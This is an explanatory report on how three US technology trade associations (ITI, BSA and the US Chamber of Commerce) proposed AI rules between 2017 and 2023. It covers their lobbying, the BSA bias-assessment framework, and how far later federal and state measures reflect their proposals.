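# US technology trade associations' proposals for AI rules, 2017 to 2023

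## The three associations and how they try to influence AI rules

Companies fund trade associations to represent their shared interests to governments and the public. Between 2017 and 2023, three US associations published documents on how government should regulate artificial intelligence and where it should not. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) published its AI policy principles in October 2017, and BSA | The Software Alliance (BSA) published a framework for managing bias in AI systems in June 2021. A commission convened by the US Chamber of Commerce published its report in March 2023. No court or agency can enforce any of these texts. Later US rules and bills resemble them in places, but it is hard to judge how strong that resemblance is as evidence of the associations' influence.

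### Members and money

ITI represents the widest range of technology companies, including hardware makers, software firms and internet companies. It describes itself as the "global voice of the tech sector" in *Information Technology Industry Council*, a profile kept by NASCIO, the association of state government technology chiefs. BSA is narrower, and calls itself the trade association of the enterprise software industry, meaning companies that sell software to businesses rather than to the public (BSA, 2023). The Chamber speaks for business in general. Ballotpedia's *U.S. Chamber of Commerce* lists its concerns from antitrust to space, and the Chamber's own *2025 Annual Report* (2025) presents it as a voice for small firms hurt by tariffs.

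These differences matter when a rule has to specify who is responsible. The developer of an AI system is the organisation that designs and builds it; the deployer is the one that uses it in its own work, such as an employer that screens applicants with it. If a hiring tool is biased, a law could hold the developer responsible, which would affect companies like BSA's members, or the employer, which would affect a large part of the Chamber's membership. Software vendors would also have reason to care about a law that holds employers responsible if it deterred them from buying the software. ITI's members include both developers and deployers, which is probably one reason to expect general language from it.

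The memberships also overlap. Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Salesforce have all belonged to both ITI and BSA. The overlap dates back to at least the early 2000s, when eWeek's *Tech Wields Its Political Clout* reported that Intel belonged to ITI, BSA, the Chamber and several other groups. So when two associations take the same position on AI, they may be expressing the views of the same companies.

The Chamber spends by far the most of the three on federal lobbying. OpenSecrets' *Client Profile*, which draws on Senate filings, puts its 2018 total at $94.8 million including subsidiaries. The Chamber itself spent $64.09 million of that, its Institute for Legal Reform $29.82 million, and its Technology Engagement Center $160,000. Ballotpedia gives $76.38 million for 2024, and the data tracker Legis1 gives $71.2 million for 2025, the highest figure for any organisation that year. Trackers' totals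 differ slightly because filers amend their reports and publishers treat subsidiaries differently.

The totals cover lobbying on every subject, so they don't measure lobbying on AI. The Washington Examiner's *Federal lobbying hit record $4.4 billion in 2024* reports that the Chamber's almost 150 lobbyists that year worked on torts, banking, trade and finance, among other things. ITI also lobbied on many subjects. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Information Technology Industry Council (ITI)* lists about sixty bills on which one outside firm lobbied for it over several years. The bills cover tax, defence, immigration, privacy and much else, and two have artificial intelligence in their titles. The firm's lobbyists included a former assistant secretary of commerce for technology policy and a former director of congressional relations at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer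 protection agency.

Association Insight's *Information Technology Industry Council* shows that ITI had revenue of $22.2 million in one year, $17.3 million of it from membership dues. Its total revenue was less than a third of what the Chamber spent on lobbying in 2025. The consulting firm Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* reports a payment of $250,000 to ITI and counts about 18% of it as lobbying. The other 82% may well include the work of drafting and publishing a set of principles. BSA also pays for representation in the states. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission's *JEAN M LEONARD lobbying for BSA* (2021) lists a lobbyist in Washington state paid $3,750 a month.

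### What a principles document is for

A company can ask Congress directly for what it wants, but an association first has to find out what all its members will accept, which it writes down as a set of principles. Once members have agreed on the text, staff can reuse it when an agency asks for views, a committee wants a witness or a legislator's office invites suggested wording for a bill, without renegotiating it each time.

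Much of this reuse happens through public comments. Before a federal agency issues a binding rule, it generally has to publish a proposal, invite written comments and consider them. Agencies also issue requests for information earlier, sometimes before they have decided whether to make a rule. States take similar input in committee hearings. CalMatters' *Business Software Alliance*, a log of testimony in California, shows BSA lobbyists appearing at least seven times between 10 and 30 June 2026.

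A common position is useful partly because of how it looks to officials. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) quotes an expert at a technical research organisation: "By far the biggest channel of influence is industry consensus." The expert thought that governments tend to defer to industry, and that an association can give officials the impression that an industry agrees. That impression may be wrong. Two interviewees from European think tanks suspected that the largest companies have more control over what associations decide, in which case the consensus partly reflects those companies' views.

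### The choices in dispute

In 2017 the United States had no general statute on AI, but existing laws still applied to companies that used it. Discrimination law covered employment, credit and housing decisions whether a manager or a program made them. Sector regulators oversaw medical devices, cars and banks. Section 5 of the FTC Act banned, and still bans, unfair or deceptive practices in commerce.

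Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a very strong case that existing law is enough. Fraud is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses, and courts can apply the existing law of tort, contract and deception to new facts. A legislature that writes rules for one technology has to guess how it will develop and write that guess into law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, agrees that punishing illegal uses after the fact should remain the main tool, but he sees a gap in it. If somebody uses an AI agent to commit 10,000 frauds in a day, the police have 10,000 cases to handle, and the developer has little legal reason to prevent more.

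Many people who want new law favour risk-based regulation, in which the rules are stricter for uses of AI that could do more harm. The heaviest duties fall on high-risk uses, meaning those that can seriously affect a person's safety, rights, or access to things such as jobs, credit, housing or health care. Ball complains that such schemes often add paperwork before anything has gone wrong and still don't make clear what responsible use looks like.

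A legislature could also rely on soft law instead of binding rules. Soft law is guidance, standards and codes of practice that no court or agency can enforce directly. It includes voluntary standards, which companies agree on in a standards body and may choose to follow. Soft law is quicker to revise than a statute but easier to ignore.

In an impact assessment, the company itself usually documents the harms its system could cause and the steps it has taken to prevent them. In a third-party audit, someone independent of the companies that make and use the system examines it. Companies have reason to prefer the assessment because it costs less and keeps trade secrets inside the company. The obvious objection is that they are judging their own systems. The laws Dickinson criticises include a 2021 New York City measure that requires a bias audit before an employer uses an AI hiring tool, and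 Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which, as enacted, required developers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination.

Neither of those is a federal law, and whether to have one is a separate dispute. A company that sells one product in fifty states has good reason to want preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. Dickinson cites a count of 1,000 AI bills in state and federal legislatures in the first four months of 2025. But if Congress preempted state rules without replacing them, there would simply be fewer rules, so much of preemption's effect depends on what Congress enacts with it.

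### What would count as evidence of influence

If an agency adopts something like an association's proposal two years after its publication, the timing and similarity alone don't show that the proposal influenced the agency.

People often cite matching text as evidence of influence, but it is weak evidence on its own. Companies, academics, foreign governments and standards bodies all use phrases like "risk-based", so the association and the agency could both have picked them up from a third party. Or the association may have written down what it expected the agency to do anyway, in which case the agency influenced the association. A match is stronger evidence when the shared text is distinctive, such as an unusual definition, an exemption with the same threshold or a shared mistake, and stronger still if an earlier government draft lacked the passage.

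A proposal cannot have shaped a rule that came before it, but coming first is only weak evidence of influence. Meeting logs, lobbying reports and comments in the agency's file show that officials could have heard the idea. The best evidence is an official's own account of why the text changed, though even that needs care, because agencies often mention comments that changed nothing. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court.

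Earlier studies of comments reached mixed conclusions about their influence on rules. The earliest studies that Tran and colleagues review found little sign that businesses had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others, using more data, found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced commenters, especially businesses, have an outsized effect on final rules. Computational studies of large numbers of comments have found at most weak associations between what commenters ask for and what rules contain.

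Wei and colleagues count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it produces a policy outcome against the public interest. An agency that takes good advice from a trade association is therefore influenced but not captured. Tran and colleagues, citing the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, note that a rule that happens to suit an industry does not establish capture either.

### Research on capture in AI policy

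Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people who work on AI policy, including a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and experts at think tanks in the United States and Europe. They approached no one who was then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 interviews. Advocacy, meaning ordinary meetings and events, came up in 13, influence through academia in 10, and information management in 9.

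Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, but the majority worried about weak regulation or none. The congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. This testimony is useful because it comes from people close to the process, but it is only testimony, and interviewees were prompted with a list of mechanisms, which invites people to recognise them. The interviews also could not trace a particular rule to a particular lobbyist. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has since provided a larger catalogue. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, but it relied on news articles, so it could include only what journalists had noticed.

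Tran and colleagues gathered 40 federal dockets on AI (the public files for proposed rules and requests for information) from ten agencies, and kept only those to which the government had eventually responded with a report, guidance or a similar document. After removing very short and duplicate submissions, they had 2,664 comments. They used language models to extract every source the commenters cited.

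The comments showed no sign that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups contained more than twice as many citations as comments from businesses. Trade associations and coalitions cited about 1.7 times as many sources as individual businesses did, with the difference concentrated in legal sources (3.3 times) and government documents (2.3 times). The two did not differ significantly in how many research articles they cited. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms write informally and their associations argue in the terms that agencies use.

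Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of capturing regulators through information. That seems right, but counting citations is a poor way to detect some of what Wei's interviewees feared, because neither private meetings nor a company's silence about what it knows of its own system produces citations. Tran and colleagues also removed reports attached to submissions, so if a trade association attached its principles to a two-page letter, the data would include only the letter. They say they do not know what effect the citations had on regulators.

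### Do technology firms want rules that keep rivals out?

According to a popular theory, large companies want regulation because they can afford to comply and their smaller rivals cannot. Dickinson argues a version of this, in which platforms that call for regulation often help to shape it and so turn public fears into "private moats". He bases this largely on the economist George Stigler's theory that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit.

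Ball disagrees, writing that technology companies have been remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats in recent decades, though he offers no survey of lobbying to support this. He worries more that other groups, such as lawyers, teachers and the health care industry, would use a central AI regulator to slow down a competitor. In a footnote, he adds that large technology firms have often used existing regulatory structures to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers, and he gives Amazon and antitrust law as an example.

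On balance, the interviews support Ball's view, with some reservations. Only three of the 17 touched on the use of AI policy against competitors. One interviewee said that moats were not yet a goal because developers had not successfully commercialised their products, a reason that now looks weaker. Another thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. But the former congressional staffer described a milder and more plausible strategy, in which a large company asks the law to require what it already does, so that it spends little more on compliance while its competitors have to catch up. A trade association that includes those competitors would have trouble endorsing this unless its largest members decided its positions.

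## ITI's AI Policy Principles, October 2017

ITI released its AI Policy Principles on 24 October 2017, after a year of work among its member companies, according to Associations Now's *Tech Lobby Group's AI Principles* (2017). Those members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft. The five-page document has three parts, which cover the responsibilities the industry accepts, what governments should do, and what the two should do together.

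ITI's president, Dean Garfield, explained the motive for the principles in Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*. He said that the industry had learned painful lessons from staying out of earlier debates about technology, and that its ability to innovate would depend on how society perceived it. Axios added that the companies hoped to stave off regulation by showing that they could police themselves. The principles could serve that purpose and still contain real commitments.

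### What the companies undertook

ITI accepted a responsibility to build principles into the design of AI "beyond compliance with existing laws", according to extracts in 9to5Mac's *Council representing Apple & other tech companies says AI could add $13T*. It said that highly autonomous systems must be consistent with international conventions on human dignity, rights and freedoms, and that companies should take steps against reasonably predictable misuse by committing to "ethics by design". According to MacRumors (2017), the safety of users and third parties must be paramount in autonomous systems, which must also have safeguards that keep humans in control of them. On data, the companies said they would test for harmful bias when they deploy a system. They also promised to work with others to reduce bias in automated decisions and to "inform a reasonable accountability framework for all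 entities" involved with autonomous systems (quoted in Digital Watch's *Tech industry groups adopts AI policy principles*).

An outsider could check a few of these promises. A researcher can send a hiring tool matched applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the scores. Someone with access to a warehouse robot can test whether its operator can stop it. But ITI set no passing standard for either test and did not promise to publish results, so a company could keep its promise by running one weak bias test in private.

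It is harder to tell whether a company has met the other commitments. There is no agreed test for ethics by design, and ITI wrote that researchers and other experts "should and do" spend a great deal of time on responsible design, which implies that the industry already meets this duty. The accountability commitment is only to take part in a discussion, so a company could keep it while opposing every proposal. Even the bias commitment has no agreed standard. In a filing with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, ITI (2021) wrote that there was no real consensus on what fairness means in AI or on what counts as reasonable mitigation.

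ITI's themes were common at the time and less distinctive than its requests to governments. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 sets of AI principles, including ITI's, and found fairness in all of them, and accountability and privacy in nearly all. A later government text that also lists fairness, safety and accountability is therefore almost no evidence of ITI's influence.

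### What ITI asked for

ITI wanted public money for what it called long-term, high-risk research in fields such as robotics, data analytics and human augmentation, according to Inside Privacy, a legal blog. The reporter for Gizmodo Australia thought this self-serving, since the companies were already investing heavily. He also noted that ITI's principles did not include funding AI safety work. That was a fair criticism of the 2017 text, but a year later ITI asked the government to invest in research on the accountability, safety, fairness and privacy of AI systems, though it did not say what its members would contribute.

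On regulation, ITI asked governments to evaluate their existing policy tools and to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" that might "inadvertently or unnecessarily" impede responsible AI. It argued that applications vary too widely for one set of rules and that overregulation would hurt start-ups and smaller businesses most. The call for caution puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a law. It rules out no particular law, since hardly anybody favours unnecessary regulation, so a member company that wanted some regulation could sign it as easily as one that wanted none.

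ITI's most concrete request was that governments not make companies hand over technology, source code, algorithms or encryption keys as a condition of doing business, as Altiorem's *AI policy principles* summarises it. ITI's stated reason was cybersecurity. This is a good reason to protect encryption keys, because anyone who steals a key can read what it protects. It is a weaker reason to stop a bank regulator from examining a lending model in confidence, where the company is probably more concerned about its trade secrets. The request also makes the promises in the first part harder to check, because officials who cannot see inside a system have to judge it from its outputs or take the company's word.

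ITI gave public-private partnerships responsibility for education, retraining and access. It wanted broader access to computing resources and training, and investment in the humanities and social sciences as well as in technical subjects. In this part ITI also conceded that if AI's value "favors only certain incumbent entities", existing gaps in wages, income and wealth could widen. This is a surprising concession from an association of incumbents, but ITI proposed wider access to resources as the remedy and no limits on incumbents.

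### Lin and Tallinn on self-regulation

Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directed the Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that ITI's approach was a middle path between no regulation and state regulation, and that it was "letting the fox guard the henhouse". Nobody can punish a company that ignores the principles, and the public may learn even less than it would from a government regulator. Lin added that the AI industry was full of start-ups and individuals that no association could recruit, whereas a law applies to all of them.

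Yet Lin was wary of quick legislation. He warned that a government that regulates too early may bet on the wrong standards, and that unnecessary rules create barriers to innovation. He thought it was a mistake to be reflexively for or against regulation, and conceded that self-regulation may be better than uninformed regulation. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, similarly told Gizmodo in an email that regulation would be needed eventually, but that research into what effective regulation looks like should come first.

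On timing, the critics were closer to ITI than the henhouse remark suggests. But Tallinn expected the waiting to end, while ITI asked for caution without naming any finding or event that would justify a new law, so it could make the same argument every year.

### How ITI's position changed

In an October 2018 comment on the federal plan for AI research, ITI (2018) repeated the 2017 principles' warning about new laws, regulations or taxes almost word for word, along with a sentence on partnerships.

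In the comment, ITI also asked for "technology neutral" policies, which do not favour or single out a particular technology, and for policies that limit mandatory requirements in favour of voluntary implementation and self-attestation, in which a company itself declares that it meets a standard. It wanted a national privacy law because it feared that more states would follow California and pass their own. An appendix listed things that standards should not do, including "limit the pace of AI innovation". Taken literally, this would exclude any standard that made a company finish a safety test before releasing a product. But ITI also wrote in the list that standards should not replace the development or updating of national laws on AI, so it was not offering them as a permanent substitute for legislation. ITI warned against premature standardisation in another comment, to NIST, so for a while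 it preferred voluntary standards to mandates but thought it too early for some of those standards.

By March 2021 ITI was encouraging governments to regulate AI to address specific harms and to take a risk-based approach, according to a summary of its Global AI Policy Recommendations by NIGP (2023), an association for public procurement. In a June 2022 submission to Brazil's Senate, ITI (2022) told the commission of jurists to regulate only where it had found gaps in existing law, and to concentrate on sensitive uses of AI instead of the technology as such. It also proposed wording for a binding duty that would require organisations to adopt suitable policies and technical measures to mitigate an application's risks, and to review them when necessary. This was a real change from 2017, when ITI had offered only to help inform an accountability framework. But ITI also argued that organisations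 are best placed to assess their own risks and to check whether their own controls work, and it opposed fixed targets for particular metrics. Companies under such a law would therefore have a great deal of say over what their legal duty required.

ITI's transparency principles of October 2022 went further on individual rights than its 2017 principles. According to the Insights Association's *New Report Recommends Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, ITI suggested that legislation could give people enough information to understand an AI decision that may harm their fundamental rights, and a way to challenge it. A rejected mortgage applicant would therefore be better off under the 2022 proposal. The 2022 principles gave priority to high-risk systems, according to Curry's *ITI Publishes Policy Principles for AI Systems* (2022), and kept the 2017 text's protection of source code.

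ITI later published an AI Accountability Framework, which sets out steps for developers and deployers of high-risk systems. The framework includes "auditability", which MeriTalk explains as an organisation keeping documentation of its risk assessments. The term could mislead, because these records make a third-party audit possible but do not ensure that anyone independent will read them.

### The White House guidance of 2020

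The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' rules, issued the federal document that most resembles ITI's position. An executive order of February 2019 required OMB to advise agencies on regulating AI outside government. Russell Vought, then its acting director, issued a draft, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), in January 2020 and the final version, memorandum M-21-06, on 17 November. Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020) reported that the Department of Transportation would draw on the principles for AI-powered drones, and the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices.

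Both versions directed agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper" AI innovation, to consider whether they needed a new rule at all, and to prefer voluntary consensus standards. ITI had asked for much the same, but both ITI and the budget office could have drawn on older federal policy. A 1993 executive order already required agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of a rule, and a statute of 1995 required them to use voluntary consensus standards unless this was impractical or against the law.

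The changes between the two versions are better evidence, because the public commented in the meantime. In the draft, agencies were to pursue flexible approaches that could adapt to rapid changes in AI. The final text required these approaches to be "technology neutral" and not to impose mandates on companies that would harm innovation. This is close to ITI's 2018 request for technology-neutral policies that limit mandatory requirements. Vought also changed "should" to "must" in the instruction that agencies give preference to voluntary standards. In the draft, agencies were to consider potential harms when deciding how much disclosure was appropriate. The final text added harms from the exploitation of disclosed information, a more general form of ITI's argument about source code.

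The comparison makes it plausible that industry comments in general affected the wording, but it does not isolate ITI's influence. Another trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had asked for technology-neutral rules in March 2020 (CCIA 2020), and the phrase "technology-neutral" has long been used in technology policy. Not all the changes favoured large companies. Vought added an instruction that agencies working with private standards bodies must not help incumbents entrench themselves, and a passage saying that rules which reduce accidents can build public trust. He also changed "should" to "must" in the section on public participation, where the change is unrelated to industry's requests. Vought gave no reasons in the memorandum for any of these edits.

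Privacy advocates got less of what they wanted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center had asked for the guidance to cover the government's own use of AI, for a ban on secret profiling, and for mandatory transparency in automated decisions about people (EPIC, 2020). The final memorandum still excluded government use and banned nothing, but it added that agencies may require disclosures so that people can make informed decisions. Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms* judged the document reasoned and its scope reasonable, but saw real cause for concern about its long-term effect on AI regulation.

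Agencies had until 17 May 2021 to submit plans for following the memorandum. By then a new administration was in office, but ITI continued to cite the memorandum. In its 2021 filing, ITI called the memorandum's principles a "useful backdrop" for NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and in 2022 it cited them to the Brazilian Senate as one sign of a general consensus on responsible AI. Regardless of who influenced whom in 2020, ITI could now present a position close to its own as US government policy.

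### Source code in trade agreements

ITI wanted trade agreements as well as domestic law to protect AI companies' intellectual property. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), signed in November 2018, appears to provide such protection. Under Article 19.16, no party may demand access to the source code of software owned by a person of another party, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using the software.

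The chronology suggests that ITI's principles did not produce the USMCA's ban on demands for source code. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement signed in February 2016, contained a very similar ban. In July 2017, three months before ITI published its principles, the US trade representative listed such a ban among the objectives for the talks that led to the USMCA. ITI may simply have been endorsing existing US trade policy. Industry had supported that policy from early on. In January 2015, US business groups, including the Chamber, protested against Chinese rules that would have made suppliers to banks hand over source code. Industry lobbying may well have shaped the USMCA clause, but through these earlier campaigns. The one notable addition after October 2017 is the word "algorithm", which appeared in ITI's text but not in the Trans-Pacific text. This is weak evidence of ITI's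 influence, because the match is small and other groups wanted the same protection.

Under an exception to the clause, a regulator or court may require a company to make source code or an algorithm available for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure. Critics, including the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that this comes too late for AI. An agency that wanted to review every high-risk system before it went on sale would have no specific investigation to cite. The exception also does not mention independent auditors or researchers.

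How much this matters depends on the kind of oversight. A bias audit that compares selection rates for men and women needs no source code, so the clause would not affect it. A licensing scheme in which officials inspect the code of every medical AI product is more likely to conflict with the clause, although a government could argue that the clause permits each inspection. The clause also protects only foreign owners. The US government could still demand code from American companies, but it would have to exempt Canadian and Mexican ones or risk a dispute.

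In October 2023 the US trade representative, Katherine Tai, withdrew American support for a similar source-code rule in talks on electronic commerce at the World Trade Organization. Her office wanted to leave Congress room to regulate large technology companies. Negotiators published a text without a source-code rule in July 2024, but the United States still did not endorse it. Tai's decision did not change Article 19.16 of the USMCA.

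## BSA's "Confronting Bias" framework, June 2021

On 8 June 2021, BSA (2021) called on governments to pass laws requiring private companies to perform impact assessments on high-risk uses of AI. ITI, by contrast, had asked governments in 2017 to be cautious about new laws. To show what an assessment might involve, BSA published a framework the same day with more than 50 actions for companies.

BSA's president, Victoria Espinel, noted that the European Union had already begun work on AI legislation. BSA may have expected some law to pass and preferred to suggest one its members could accept. Even so, it was asking for a legal duty that would apply to those members.

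### How the framework works

BSA's *Confronting Bias* defines an AI system as biased if it "systematically and unjustifiably" gives worse results to members of particular demographic groups. BSA considers it justifiable for a lender's model to use income, although income correlates with gender, because income is reasonably related to whether someone can repay a loan. Shoe size also correlates with gender but has nothing to do with repayment. Owning a Mac rather than a PC is a harder case because it may help predict repayment, but BSA warns that it correlates closely with race.

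Bias can enter at three stages. At the design stage, a company may choose the wrong thing for the system to predict, or train it on data that reflect past discrimination, leave people out or carry the prejudices of whoever labelled them. Boston's app for reporting potholes, for example, received too many reports from affluent neighbourhoods, where more residents had smartphones. During development, a team may pick input variables that stand in for race or sex, or fit a single model to groups that differ. The risk of complications from diabetes varies by ethnicity, so one model may work badly for some patients. After deployment, the population may change, or a customer may use the system for a purpose the developer did not intend.

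BSA wants companies to divide the work of catching bias among separate teams. One team would build the product, a compliance team would oversee the assessments, and a governance team, ideally led by senior managers, would maintain the process. BSA also recommends that people who did not develop the system review its test results, and that the company's leaders be accountable for the "go/no-go" decision on high-risk systems.

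The framework divides its instructions into two functions, impact assessment and risk mitigation. Each function contains categories of work for each stage, such as examining data for potential biases. Each category contains "diagnostic statements", which are the individual actions. One is for the company to evaluate whether its data are representative, and an accompanying comment suggests comparing the demographics of the training data with those of the population where the system will operate.

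### The hospital triage system

BSA's most useful example is a system that hospitals widely used to decide which patients needed care most. In 2019 researchers discovered that it favoured healthier white patients over sicker patients from minorities. The system used past health costs to estimate health needs. Minority patients had lower costs because they had had less access to care, so the system underestimated how ill they were.

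Under the framework, the developer would start by writing down what problem the system should solve and what the model predicts. The problem would be finding the patients who most need care, and the prediction would be health costs. Somebody would then have to justify treating cost as equivalent to need, and this step is probably the best chance to catch the error.

The company next chooses a measure of fairness, and it could easily miss the problem at this step. In the 2019 study, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with the same score later had similar costs. A company that defined fairness as equal accuracy in predicting costs would have judged the system fair. Comparing the health of patients with the same score would have shown that the Black patients were sicker.

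Later, a review of the data for historical bias could reveal the unequal access to care. The hospital would also monitor the system in use and give staff and patients a way to report concerns. But if the company knew about a risk and left it in place, under the framework it would only need to document why it considered the risk acceptable.

### Dividing responsibility between developer and deployer

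In BSA's view, whether the developer or the hospital should do this work depends on how the developer supplies the model. If every hospital gets the same pre-trained model, which BSA calls a universal, static model, the developer bears most of the responsibility. If hospitals can customise or retrain the model with their own data, the two share it. If the developer builds a bespoke model from one hospital's data, they still share responsibility, but most of the obligations fall on the hospital.

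There is a good practical case for dividing the work between developers and deployers. In written testimony to the U.S. House of Representatives, Aaron Cooper, BSA's vice president for global policy, noted that some customers do not let the developer see the data they use to retrain a model. In those cases, the developer cannot check the data. The deployer also knows more about how its staff use the system and what complaints they receive.

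BSA's division of responsibility between developers and deployers suits its members, who mostly sell to deployers. BSA says responsibility should depend on which party "determines the purposes and means" of training the underlying model. When a hospital commissions a bespoke model, the hospital sets the purpose, but the developer trains the model and probably knows far more about testing for bias. BSA's criterion therefore only weakly supports placing most of the responsibility on the hospital. A vendor could also reduce its share of responsibility by offering customisation that few customers use.

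The wording of the criterion suggests that BSA took the idea from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which defines a data controller as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data, and gives controllers different duties from the companies that process data for them. The EU's draft AI Act of April 2021 also had separate duties for "providers" and "users" of AI. A distinction between developers and deployers in a later US bill is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that BSA influenced the bill.

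### Self-assessment, audits and lawsuits

BSA leaves the choice of fairness measure to the company. It argues that there are at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them at once. That is a good reason to choose a measure for each use, but not a reason for the company to make the choice. A regulator could set one measure for hiring tools and another for lending. BSA does ask companies to record why they chose their measure, which would allow outsiders to challenge the choice if they had access to the record.

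In a letter about a California bill, BSA (2023) asked legislators not to make companies routinely send their assessments to a regulator, though it accepted that a regulator could request them under existing powers. It argued that companies would have more incentive to assess themselves thoroughly without this requirement. This is probably partly true, since a company that expects officials to read every assessment may avoid writing down bad news. But a regulator needs a reason to request an assessment, and bias in a hiring tool is hard to detect from outside because rejected applicants rarely learn how others fared.

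In the same letter BSA opposed letting individuals sue deployers whose tools discriminated against them. It preferred a single state regulator, because courts might reach conflicting conclusions. It also warned of "secondary business-on-business litigation" that would shift obligations from one company to another. That concern helps explain why an association of software vendors would object to lawsuits against its members' customers, who might then sue the vendors.

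BSA (2025) argued that third-party AI auditing was immature, with no comprehensive standards, no robust framework for auditors' professional conduct and too few resources. These are real problems, although New York City's hiring-tool law already relies on audits. But BSA gave them among its reasons for opposing AB 1405, a California bill that would have begun to regulate AI auditors. It wanted international bodies to write the standards instead. The lack of an agreed test for fairness is as much a problem for self-assessments, which BSA was willing to see made compulsory.

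### The October 2021 hearing

Cooper presented the framework to a House task force on AI on 13 October 2021. According to the hearing transcript, *Beyond I, Robot* (House Committee on Financial Services, 2022), he said discrimination that would be illegal if done by a person should also be illegal if done by an AI system. His written testimony asked Congress to require impact assessments before organisations deploy high-risk systems. When Representative Anthony Gonzalez asked why flexibility mattered, Cooper answered that one set of regulations could not suit both an algorithm that picks children's videos and a tool that helps farmers improve crop yields.

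Meredith Broussard, a journalism professor at New York University, called it an "open secret" that AI systems discriminate. She cited an investigation by The Markup, a news outlet, which found that mortgage algorithms were 40 to 80 percent more likely to turn down applicants of colour than white ones. She also said that when the International Baccalaureate cancelled its exams because of the pandemic, it assigned grades using an algorithm that drew on schools' past results, which penalised strong students at poor schools.

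Broussard wanted the government to register and audit high-risk systems. She also proposed a regulatory sandbox, in which companies would test their algorithms for bias and regulators would have a limited view of the results but not of trade secrets. A working sandbox would remove one of the main objections to outside scrutiny, but she was still helping to develop a prototype. Broussard consulted for an auditing company, so she too had a commercial interest in her proposals. Miriam Vogel, who ran the nonprofit EqualAI, also recommended routine audits, and Representative Ayanna Pressley called frequent, independent audits critical.

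The witnesses agreed about much of the problem, including the need for diverse teams and checks throughout a system's life, but differed over who should do the checking. Nobody asked Cooper whether he would accept compulsory independent audits. He said good records would let people "go back and audit" after something went wrong, but by then the system might have turned down many borrowers. Meg King of the Wilson Center, a think tank, said companies could not risk developing slowly when a competitor might reach the market first. This is a reason to doubt that companies would follow BSA's framework unless a law made them.

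### NIST's framework and the federal bills

BSA submitted its framework to NIST, which was preparing the AI Risk Management Framework at Congress's direction. NIST published the final version in January 2023. Like BSA's framework, it divided the work into functions and categories and made executives responsible for decisions about risk. It also used the phrase "go/no-go" for the decision whether to proceed with a system.

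Cooper had told the House that BSA modelled its framework on NIST's earlier ones. NIST's 2014 cybersecurity framework already had functions, categories and subcategories, so BSA borrowed that structure from NIST. The phrase "go/no-go" is slightly better evidence that BSA influenced NIST, but engineers have used it for decades. NIST's AI framework also covered much more than bias, including safety, security and privacy. For regular assessments, it suggested internal experts who had not been front-line developers, independent assessors, or both, while BSA had asked only for a review by personnel who had not worked on the system.

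Democrats in Congress had proposed compulsory impact assessments before BSA released its framework. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, first introduced in April 2019, would have directed the FTC to require them for high-risk systems. BSA endorsed this existing idea and added a detailed method. The 2022 version of the bill would have required companies to send the FTC annual summaries of their assessments, and the agency would have published some of the contents.

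The American Data Privacy and Protection Act, which a House committee approved by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022, would have required large data holders to assess their algorithms if these posed a consequential risk of harm. Developers would also have had to evaluate their algorithms' design. Both bills, neither of which became law, contained the duty that BSA had called for in 2021, but also the routine reporting to a regulator that it opposed in California in 2023.

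### California, Connecticut and Workday

The California bill was AB 331, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In *Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan’s AB 331 Regulating Automated Decision Tools Passes Committee* (2023), her office traced the bill to President Biden's "AI bill of rights", a set of principles the White House published in 2022. BSA wrote that the bill's approach "aligns well with the BSA Framework". BSA supported the bill's impact assessments, governance programmes and separate duties for developers and deployers.

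Besides opposing private lawsuits and routine disclosure, BSA objected to the range of decisions the bill covered. It feared the wording would cover software that schedules medical appointments or fast-food workers' shifts, and it wanted to limit the bill to decisions such as eligibility for a service. It also asked that companies repeat an assessment between annual reviews only when a tool's purpose changed materially, not after every significant update. That would save work, but an update can introduce bias without changing the tool's purpose.

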